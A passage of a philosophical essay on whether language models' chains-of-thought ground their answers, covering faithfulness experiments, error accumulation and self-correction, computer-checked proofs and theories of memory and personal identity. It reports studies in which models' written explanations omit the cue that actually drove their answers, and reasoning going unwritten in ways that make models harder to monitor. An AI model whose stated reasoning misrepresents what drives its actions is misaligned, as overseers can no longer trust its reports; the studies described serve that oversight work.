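In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) concludes that language models lack the basing relation. In one task, a model suggested ways to make programs run faster. Only 41% of its explanations matched what happened, but its suggestions worked considerably more often. In another, the model adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. Its explanations were right 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time.

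This is weak evidence about whether an action is based on an explanation. A doctor may choose a treatment because of a correct diagnosis and still fail to cure the patient, and someone can act successfully because of a false belief. Testing whether the action depends on the explanation requires changing the explanation and seeing whether the action changes too.

In 2023, researchers began testing whether language models' answers depend on their chains-of-thought. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, and found that how much the answers changed varied widely between tasks. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but gave other reasons in their written explanations. The models in both studies are long out of date, but later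 researchers have kept the methods.

Removing the reasoning often changes few answers on short questions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) replaced the chain with an ellipsis, and at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 model-task combinations. More answers changed when they substituted a chain supporting a wrong answer. Every model changed more than half of its answers on an anachronism-spotting task, even though reasoning improved accuracy least on that task.

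So a model may follow reasoning that it doesn't need. On Swain's theory, the model's answer might still be based on that reasoning, because the text would have determined the answer in other circumstances. On a simple causal theory it isn't, and the model is closer to the student with the calculator, whose proof makes no difference to what she believes.

The answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the content of the reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, cutting the reasoning in half changed many decisions, and replacing the missing half with neutral filler changed even more. The researchers then compared the half-length reasoning with filler and found that the content had a real but modest effect. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes another explanation for some earlier results, which is that a model reading a finished chain mainly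 follows whichever sentence states the answer. If so, inserting a mistake into that sentence will have a large effect, even if the model worked through the earlier steps properly when it wrote them.

Removing a step can also have little effect on the answer even if the model relied on that step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models often still reach the right answer after researchers remove or alter one important step, because other steps contain enough to recover it. Similarly, a prover with two proofs of a lemma can lose either one and keep the lemma, even if her belief rests on both.

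In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how probable each answer would be if the model had to answer after each step. The model typically went from changing guesses to one stable answer in a single step, well before the chain ended. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they don't affect the answer.

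Some of those steps may be checks, however, and a check that finds no mistake doesn't change the answer, just as a mathematician who rereads her proof doesn't usually change the theorem. To show that the later steps serve no purpose, researchers would also have to put a mistake in the earlier ones and see whether the model caught it. "Commitment" here also means only that a probability has settled. In the √2 proof, the conclusion is settled before line 1 because the user has asked for a proof that √2 is irrational, and the question is whether line 7 depends on lines 1, 3 and 6.

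### Writing reasoning and keeping it

Writing out reasoning could help a model by giving it more computation before it acts, and keeping that reasoning could help by giving later steps something to consult. Most of these experiments don't separate the two effects. Mouseli and Moayedi separated them with a small file-system task in *Computation, Not Memory* (October 2026).

The model manages three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching a locked one, and leave the report locked. The opening message gives the state of each lock. After the model's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program flips the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The model therefore has to combine the opening message with the later announcements, as a prover combines facts from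 different places. For example, if beta.log starts locked and the program flips its lock twice, it is locked again.

Mouseli and Moayedi ran two models from the Qwen family, with 8 and 9 billion weights, for eight turns per episode. In one condition, the model gave commands without reasoning. In another, it reasoned before every command, but the software deleted the reasoning before the next turn. In the third, the software kept all the reasoning. The announcements and past commands stayed in the context throughout. The table shows what share of the model's attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder targeted a locked file.

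| Model and setting | No reasoning | Reasons each turn, old reasoning deleted | Reasons each turn, old reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, plain-text format | 27.1% | 17.7% | 7.6% |

For Qwen3-8B, writing the reasoning cut violations by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping it cut them by another 0.5, which could be due to chance. Mouseli and Moayedi calculate with 95% confidence that the effect of keeping was at most 7.6% of the effect of writing. The bound is much higher for Qwen3.5-9B, at 44%, and for Qwen3-8B in the longer episodes, at 21%, where keeping the reasoning clearly helped.

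The last row looks like an exception because keeping the reasoning there cut violations by about 10 points. The old reasoning probably helped mainly by prompting the model to write more, and only partly, if at all, as a record to consult. In that run, the researchers wrote the history as plain text instead of using the chat format the model was trained on. When this history showed only commands, the model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 87% of turns, compared with 13% when the history included old reasoning.

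Keeping old reasoning also helped when the model could not reason afresh, lowering Qwen3-8B's violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions across 400 saved decisions. But relying on old notes led to errors when they went out of date. The researchers selected 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the program then locked it. Without new reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases if it still had its notes and in 10 if it didn't. With both its notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21. In a rerun, the model moved the file in 26 cases, and labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence halved this to 13. Part of the model's trouble here was telling similar announcements apart, as it might be with several versions of line 5.

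The study also shows that a model can act against a correct record. When the researchers put an accurate table of every lock just before the command, 32% of Qwen3-8B's attempts still targeted locked files, compared with 6% when the command followed the model's own reasoning.

To test whether Qwen3-8B acted on its reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, the model never moved the locked file. When given reasoning written for the other history, it moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 pairs, almost as often as it moved the unlocked file with the same reasoning (45). In another test, they left the reasoning in place and changed only the explicit statements that the file was locked or unlocked. This changed the move in only one pair. The model apparently followed the plan its reasoning had reached rather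 than the premises behind it.

Millière and Buckner observe that when a person writes a proof on a scratchpad, each step is a key part of the input to the next, and that this isn't necessarily true of a model's reasoning. They cite evidence that a chain's validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right. Mouseli and Moayedi's swaps show a strong dependence on the text, but if only the conclusion changes, this isn't the dependence a proof needs, because later steps should also depend on earlier ones. For example, a prover who noticed that line 3 had been changed to "p is odd" should not go on to derive the same contradiction.

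The edit test is limited because the researchers changed the premises after the model had written its plan. A person who has finished a calculation and copied out the total might not notice a changed digit further up the page either. Changing line 3 before the model writes line 4 would better test whether a proof develops from its earlier lines.

The results favour fresh judgment over preservation for this task, but the task makes fresh judgment easy. Counting three flips is quick, but proving a hard lemma again may take thousands of tokens. A proved lemma also doesn't go out of date the way a lock does, unless the model withdraws it or it depended on a supposition that no longer holds. Keeping earlier work may therefore matter much more in long proofs. The 16-turn episodes are slight evidence of this, but tests of two small models moving files are too limited to settle the question.

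### Steps that nobody writes down

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely follows improvements in the initial training on text.

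If a model works out that q is even without using line 5, line 5 isn't the basis of line 6, however well the proof reads. The model may still have a good basis for line 6 in computation it never wrote down, or it may have reproduced the line from a textbook. Nobody can tell which by reading the proof. Removing line 5 doesn't help either, because the model would still write line 6 in both cases.

Leaving work unwritten doesn't by itself make a model unlike Burge's prover, who keeps her lemma in her mind and not on paper. A model that relies on cached results of unwritten work may resemble her more closely than one that relies on its text. But researchers would have to show that those results include the lemma and that later steps rely on it as established. A model can also leave only so much unwritten. Millière and Buckner note that some problems with many dependent steps are beyond a single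 forward pass, so the model has to spread the work over several passes, usually by writing the steps down.

People skip steps too. In line 6, the prover writes that q is even "by the same lemma" without writing that 2k² is even, and readers accept this. If asked, she can supply the missing step, as a model can, but either may give a new argument instead of the one originally used. Asking for the missing step is still useful. The student who "proved" that √4 is irrational might have caught her false step if she had written out the rule behind it and tried it on a few numbers.

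## Whether errors accumulate in long proofs and how checking limits them

In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that language models are bound to fail at long outputs because a small chance of error at each token compounds. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example, in which a 1% chance of error per token leaves a chain of 100 tokens entirely correct only about 37% of the time. This calculation uses the product rule for reliability and assumes that errors are independent, every step is equally likely to be wrong, and no error is corrected.

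### A chain with and without checks

Suppose each step of a 100-step proof has a 1% chance of being wrong. The proof then has about a 37% chance of being sound. If someone checks every step and has a 90% chance of catching and repairing each mistake, whatever its cause, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of a sound proof rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Steps | No checks | One check | Two independent checks |
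|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

Each further independent check lets the proof be ten times as long with the same reliability, so a careful prover can offset the product rule with fairly little extra work. But if the 10% of mistakes that the first check misses are all like the student's false step about √4, which looked right to her every time, a second check by the same person catches none of them.

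Checkers can also introduce errors by changing correct steps. If the first checker does this to one correct step in a thousand, the chance that a 100-step proof is sound falls from 90% to about 82%.

The formula is also very sensitive to the error rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to s. If p is the accuracy per step, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p). A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so an improvement that looks trivial on a short test lets it complete a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success.

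Arbuzov and colleagues mainly dispute the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. They cite a finding that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and suggest that the others carry almost no risk of error. If nine tokens in a 100-token text each have a 1% risk and the rest have none, the whole text is correct 91% of the time. They also think that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, but they haven't fitted this model to data. The model seems less plausible for proofs than for essays, because nearly every line of a proof contains a word like "even" or "not" that has to be right.

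### Models that see their own mistakes

To measure how error rates change along a chain, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without a chain-of-thought, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns.

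The error rate per turn also rose. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. Larger models stayed more accurate over long histories that were correct, but past errors still lowered accuracy even in models with over 200 billion weights. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

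This breaks the assumption of independence and makes long chains less reliable than the product rule predicts. The problem goes beyond carrying a wrong total forward, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong.

However, Qwen3 models that wrote a chain-of-thought before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they may have worked out each total afresh. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain-of-thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six. With a chain-of-thought, DeepSeek-R1 did over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. By the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These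 models date from late 2024 and 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

In a proof, each step may depend on the one before, unlike in addition, where the order doesn't matter. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a calculation with a fixed order by having gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard function that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code. The model had to make 196 calls to simple tools and copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. A single error makes the final code wrong, so with 99% accuracy per step, the model would succeed about 14% of the time.

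With one provider's software, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some because the model looped or stopped early and some because the researchers aborted them. The success rate was therefore 62% of the runs that produced an answer, or 20% of all runs. It fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, and also when the software kept the same words but put them in the visible reply instead of the reasoning section. The model seems to depend on having its earlier reasoning in the same section as during training.

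The mistakes were unevenly spread. In seven long runs the model jumped from round 39 of the calculation straight to round 48, and no successful run contained this jump. If a model tends to make a mistake at a particular place, a second reading by the same model might well miss it.

### Whether the risk per step rises or falls

The evaluation group METR records whether AI agents (models that act through software tools) complete practical tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing per minute of human work, so doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. He thought the fit between this model and the data suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

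Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. One of the curve's parameters equals 1 if the risk is constant and is lower if the risk falls as a task goes on. Its fitted value was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which would mean that people do relatively better on very long tasks.

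But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't establish that risk falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of them, while the other half are hard, and its chance is 10%. The agent then completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first, although the risk within each task is constant.

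Zhao proposes running the same task several times, because agreement between runs helps separate hard tasks from unlucky attempts. In METR's older data, this method gives evidence against a falling risk for the five frontier models. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on longer, which can't be tested with these data.

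The same difficulty affects *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). On puzzles about rearranging items, GPT-4o solved 78% of those needing 10 moves and 34% of those needing 30. A constant error rate per move would give 47% at 30 moves, so accuracy fell faster than exponentially. But the longer puzzles may also be harder to solve, and GPT-4o is an old model. It is still unclear whether the risk of error per step generally rises or falls.

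### Committed failures and persistent uncertainty

A wrong answer can come from an early mistake that the model never questions, or from doubt that it never resolves. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tried to distinguish these two causes using the probabilities that models assign to each token. They trained a simple program to predict from these probabilities whether the final answer would be wrong. They called the failures committed if the program predicted best from an early part of the chain, and persistently uncertain if it needed the whole chain.

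They tested combinations of models and question sets, using models including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put 14 of the 23 cases they analysed in the committed group and 9 in the other. The evidence for two distinct kinds is fairly weak. The early part usually predicted failure only slightly better than the whole. The researchers also used this difference to sort the cases, so finding it in all 14 committed cases confirms little.

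A user can detect when a model is unsure by running it several times on the same problem, because its answers will tend to differ. This check misses an error that the model repeats on every run, since the answers will agree.

### How often models repair their mistakes

Models trained to write a long chain-of-thought often go back over their work, but this does not guarantee that they find their mistakes. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 may verify a solution several times in much the same way.

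*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct an error in their own output with how well they correct the same error when it appears to come from someone else. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), 14 open models failed on average 64.5% of the time to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in another's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89.3%. In *Self-Correction Bench*, adding "But" also helped, though on two of the three problem sets the models still did better when the error came from outside. The models could therefore find many of these errors but usually didn't check for them.

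*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), a smaller experiment on four open models, also identifies failure to notice errors as a cause. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was, so this wasn't the only cause.

A model's final answer can be right even when an error remains in its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning of small versions of DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics problems. The models left the mistake uncorrected but still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, another small model, explicitly went back and recovered in 42.7% of cases on the same problems and in 81.9% on a harder set.

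Hidden repair is good enough for someone who only wants the answer, but a proof with a false line is invalid even if its last line is true. The product rule gives the chance that every written step is correct, while these experiments measure whether the final answer is correct. A model's answers may therefore hold up well over long chains even as the chance of a fully correct chain keeps falling.

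How often computer-using agents recover from their own errors depends on the setting. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) on desktop tasks and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) on web tasks. If a model repaired 55% of its mistakes in the 100-step example, its chance of a sound chain would rise from 37% to about 64%, well below the 90% that good checking gives.

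*SecondChance* (2026) set a stricter standard, complete recovery, which requires more than correcting the original error. Agents achieved it in only 22 of 1,437 runs without help, and in 72 when given a repair plan. The newest model named in the results, GPT-6.1 Sol, did best in one of the three environments, where it recovered completely in 34% of its runs with a plan. Some of the errors cannot be fixed, though. A prover's task is easier in this respect, because she can always cross out a bad line and everything that depends on it.

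The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of three older models in which the strongest model corrected a smaller share of its own errors than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7%. One explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are the ones it is least able to detect. The strongest model still ends up with far fewer mistakes, but its checks are less independent than its accuracy suggests.

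### A million steps by voting

Checks from outside the chain can do much better. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

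For each move, the software made several separate calls to the model. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no other history, so the model had no record of past mistakes to imitate. The software discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

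1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The model's actual error rate was low enough for a lead of three to suffice, and the system made no mistakes.

Voting works only if the errors on a step differ from call to call. They mostly did here, but the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the researchers allowed long replies. A few steps were evidently harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle also suits the method because the position of the disks contains everything needed for the next move. But in a proof, the next step may depend on any earlier lemma, and somebody has to find the strategy first.

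### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians faced a proof too long for people to check well before language models existed. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. The proof was short and its readers were experts, so human checking isn't always independent either.

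Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They then drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed two things:

1. The smallest map that needs five colours must contain at least one arrangement on the list.
2. If a map containing one of these arrangements needs five colours, so does some smaller map.

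These contradict each other, so no map needs five colours. The computer did the second part, which took over a thousand hours, and nobody could check all of it by hand.

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians count as a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through it and see that it is correct. Nobody had done this for the computer's part, so mathematicians believed it because a reliable machine had produced the result. Tymoczko compared this to an experiment and concluded that people know the theorem partly on empirical grounds. He imagined mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought appealing to a computer had the same form, although there is better evidence that computers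 are reliable.

Paul Teller replied that surveyability isn't part of what makes something a proof. People need to survey a proof to check it, and the computer only gave them another way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that the case wasn't new. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers also assumes that she calculated correctly, so if that assumption makes the four-colour theorem empirical, much of older mathematics is empirical too.

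Burge's account of memory suggests an answer to Detlefsen and Luker. The person adding numbers relies on her own competence without needing it as a premise, just as a prover relies on memory without arguing from it. She has also seen each step at some point, so she once had a warrant for each that memory could preserve. Nobody has gone through most of the computer's steps in the four-colour proof, so nobody ever had such a warrant for them. This makes it different from a proof that is merely too long to hold in mind at once.

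In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Burge argued that a mathematician who learns a theorem from a computer could know it a priori. He held that people are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true, unless they have reason to doubt it, and that a computer's output can count as such a source. The mathematician has to see the printout, but on this view her eyesight only gives her access to the result and adds nothing to her reasons for believing it.

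The argument depends on the view of testimony that Burge later abandoned. Graham explains that, for Burge, a single empirical element in a warrant makes the whole warrant empirical. If a printout works like an assertion, then Burge's later position implies that the mathematician's grounds are empirical, as Tymoczko claimed. It doesn't follow that the proof itself is any less mathematical, so Teller's reply still holds.

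In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof used the same kind of argument as Appel and Haken's, and the computer checked all of it, including the parts that people had previously checked by hand.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it puts all the function's "non-trivial" zeros on a single line, and so limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from what mathematicians expect. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with no accompanying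 paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

Lean has a small core program called the kernel, which checks proofs by applying a fixed set of rules. In the √2 proof, line 6 could use the lemma that, for every whole number n, if n² is even then n is even. The file would apply this lemma to q and supply a proof that q² is even. The kernel would put q in place of n, check that the supplied proof establishes "q² is even", and accept "q is even". If the file supplied a proof about p² by mistake, the kernel would reject the step.

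The kernel checks a lemma's proof once, and later proofs can then use the lemma's exact statement without rechecking the proof. A human prover may forget that a lemma requires x to be nonzero, but the kernel rejects any use of the lemma that lacks a proof of this condition. The kernel compares only a few statements at each step, so it doesn't need an overview of the argument. Claude's false starts don't affect the check because the kernel checks only the finished file.

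The file could still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis, or the kernel could have a fault. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both possibilities. Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

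Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found that a second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. The checks also found that these theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

The main danger in a proof with that many items lies in the kernel and the statement of the theorem, which are short enough for people to examine closely. A correct kernel is right about every step, however many there are, and a faulty one may be wrong wherever the same fault matters, so the main danger no longer grows in proportion to the length of the proof. It would therefore be wrong to give each item an independent one-in-a-million chance of hiding a mistake and conclude that the chance that all are right is only about 23%. Random hardware errors could still increase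 with length, but they would be very unlikely to produce the same false result on dozens of machines.

### What a mathematician knows when she accepts the proof

Suppose a mathematician believes the Riemann hypothesis because of these checks. Her reasoning resembles the substitute proof that Locke gave to the man who had forgotten his geometry:

1. Several independent programs accepted this file as a proof of Mathlib's statement.
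2. Whatever these programs accept follows from Lean's axioms.
3. Lean's axioms are true.
4. Mathlib's statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says.
5. So the Riemann hypothesis is true.

She can check premise 4 by reading a few definitions. Premises 2 and 3 are mathematical, though she may take them on trust. Premise 1 is about what happened on certain computers in November 2026, so her knowledge is empirical by Chisholm's standard and Burge's later one. If she ran the checker herself, she would no longer have to rely on other people's reports, but she would still rely on a machine and on her eyes.

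This is no reason to doubt that she knows the theorem. Her grounds for believing it are probably better than those of most people who have worked through a long proof alone, and much better than those of Kempe's readers, even though they could survey every line.

But she has not demonstrated the theorem in Descartes's sense, because she hasn't seen that each step follows, and she can't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version had 265 pages and still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further claims that it didn't prove outright. A much shorter Lean proof, of about 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that proof too. Mathematicians may eventually turn it into something a person can follow, which would give anyone who followed it a second reason to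 believe a theorem she already knew.

A chain-of-thought in ordinary English has no kernel to check it, so a reader who accepts its conclusion has nothing like premise 1 unless somebody translates the argument into a language such as Lean or checks it in some other independent way.

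## Whether preserved justification requires one lasting reasoner

A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Lean's kernel would accept the same file even if each lemma had a different author. In "Memory and Persons" (2003), Burge argues that human reasoning is different because a prover can simply rely on an earlier step only if the step is her own, so she has to last from the beginning of her proof to the end.

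### Steps that belong to the thinker

Burge starts from the claim that inference over time reuses earlier steps with their warrant unchanged. Burge says the same of reasoning about what to do, in a passage that Matthen quotes. When the prover uses her lemma at line 6 of the √2 proof, she doesn't prove it again or argue that she must have proved it. Burge holds that relying on it this way supports her conclusion only if her memory keeps the lemma as something *she* accepted.

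A de se marker, from the Latin for "about oneself", is the element that ties a mental state to the thinker as his or her own. Burge thinks animals have them too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dog that remembers where *its* bone is, and not merely where there is a bone. In vision, the marker fixes the point from which the animal sees, perhaps between its eyes, and relates what the animal sees to its needs and goals.

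Intentions show why the marker matters. Suppose a woman intends to post a letter this afternoon and her brother posts it first. The letter is on its way, but she has not done what she intended. To keep track of whether she has done it, she has to remember the intention as hers.

For inference, the argument can be set out in four lines:

1. A thinker who reasons over time relies on earlier steps without establishing them again.
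2. This supports her conclusion only if her memory keeps those steps with a de se marker.
3. A marker kept in memory presupposes that the thinker who took the step is the one now using it.
4. So reasoning over time requires a thinker who persists.

The argument depends mostly on line 2. Burge thinks that without the marker, the prover would need to acquire a new warrant for the lemma every time she used it, which would make reasoning over time impossible. The marker has to be part of how she holds the lemma, because an extra premise such as "I proved this lemma" would turn her reasoning into Locke's substitute proof. If Matthen is right that people retain traces and construct beliefs from them, either the trace includes the marker or the mind adds it when constructing the belief.

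Burge's 1998 work on the concept "I" suggests why it matters whose step it is. He argues that a reason to change one's mind sometimes applies immediately, with nothing further to consider. A prover who discovers a mistake in line 3 of her own proof has to give up whatever she based on that line, but if she discovers the same mistake in a stranger's proof, the stranger has to make the revision.

Line 3 is easier to doubt. The marker has to link the prover's use of the lemma to the right earlier thought, but a looser relation than being the same person might be enough.

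### Remembering what somebody else did

On the usual reading, Locke held that memory makes someone the same person over time. A woman would then be the person who proved a lemma ten years ago because she remembers proving it. Bishop Butler objected that this is circular. People can remember only their own experiences, so calling her state a memory already assumes that she proved the lemma.

Shoemaker (1970) described an unusual feature of memories of one's own actions. If a man remembers shouting, and his memory is full and accurate, he can't be wrong in thinking that he was the one who shouted. But if he remembers *somebody else* shouting, he can be wrong about who it was even if his memory of the event is accurate.

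Quasi-memory is like memory but without this guarantee. Someone who quasi-remembers doing something can infer only that somebody did it (Roache 2006, *A Defence of Quasi-Memory*). If surgeons could copy a memory of proving a lemma from one mathematician's brain into another's, the second mathematician would quasi-remember proving it. Shoemaker and Derek Parfit used quasi-memory to answer Butler. They could say that a person persists because the right quasi-memories and other mental connections link her earlier and later states, without assuming that she is the same person. Philosophers call such accounts reductionist because they explain personal identity through something more basic.

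Burge replies that the explanation is still circular. He argues that only a creature with a mind can quasi-remember, and that having a mind involves perceiving, acting or reasoning over time. These require de se markers, which presuppose a thinker who persists. So even if "quasi-memory" can be defined without mentioning identity, no creature could have quasi-memories unless it also had genuine ones. John McDowell has argued separately that the newer accounts are open to a version of Butler's objection. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) criticises his argument.

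In *Careers and quareers*, Shoemaker (2009) answers Burge by imagining "Parfit people", who are psychologically like us but split in two like amoebas at twenty-one, after which only one offshoot may live. The lives of the original person and the survivor together make up a "quareer". The survivor can quasi-remember the original's childhood, and Shoemaker thinks warrant is preserved too.

Suppose a Parfit person proves a lemma the evening before she splits, and the survivor uses it the next morning. If the split ended one person's existence and began another's, Burge has to say that the survivor can't simply rely on the lemma. But she seems as well placed to rely on it as any mathematician who returns to a proof after a night's sleep. Shoemaker thinks she needs only a de se* marker, which ties the lemma to her quareer.

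Burge could say that the original person survives as the remaining offshoot, so only one person was ever involved. This is a natural reply, since nobody else has a claim to be her. But if his reason is that her mental life continues in the offshoot, he is close to accepting the reductionist account.

Shoemaker adds that reductionists can also answer Butler without quasi-memory. A state is a belief partly because of what it later causes in the person who has it, and she is the same person over time partly because her earlier states have such effects on her later ones. He proposes a "package deal" that defines belief and personal identity together, much as two equations can determine two unknowns that neither could determine alone.

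Another defence accepts that reasoning requires a thinker who persists but questions what persisting involves. A football match lasts ninety minutes by having different parts at different times. If people persist in the same way, the stage of the prover that writes line 1 and the stage that writes line 6 belong to one thinker, as Burge requires. A reductionist can still say that causal connections join these stages into one thinker.

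Marya Schechtman raises a different objection to quasi-memory. She holds that a memory's content depends partly on the rest of the person's mind, so some of that content would be lost if the memory were transplanted into someone else. In *Further thoughts on memory*, Bernecker replies that cases of amnesia and multiple personality disorder cast doubt on this, and that imagined cases of people splitting in two suggest that one person could quasi-remember another's past.

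For long proofs, Shoemaker and Burge disagree less than it first appears. Shoemaker's de se* marker still ties each step to one lasting thing, a quareer, so his prover can't adopt a line from just any source. They disagree about how strict the tie has to be.

### The detective and his diary

Barnett argues in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* that remembering a lemma is not like receiving a message from an earlier self. He imagines a detective who concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. The detective later reports this to the chief of police without thinking back to the clues. Years afterwards, when he has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, he finds an old diary in which he wrote that Plum was the murderer.

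When the detective makes his report, his justification depends on how good his clues were. The chief doesn't know the clues, so his justification depends on his grounds for trusting the detective. Barnett thinks the detective with the diary is in the chief's position.

His argument uses pairs of beliefs. Suppose the detective formed one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday he still remembers all his reasons but isn't thinking about them. Barnett says that the Monday belief is justified and the Tuesday belief is not. The detective can reasonably be expected to give up the Tuesday belief, since he can still recall the bad reasons he based it on.

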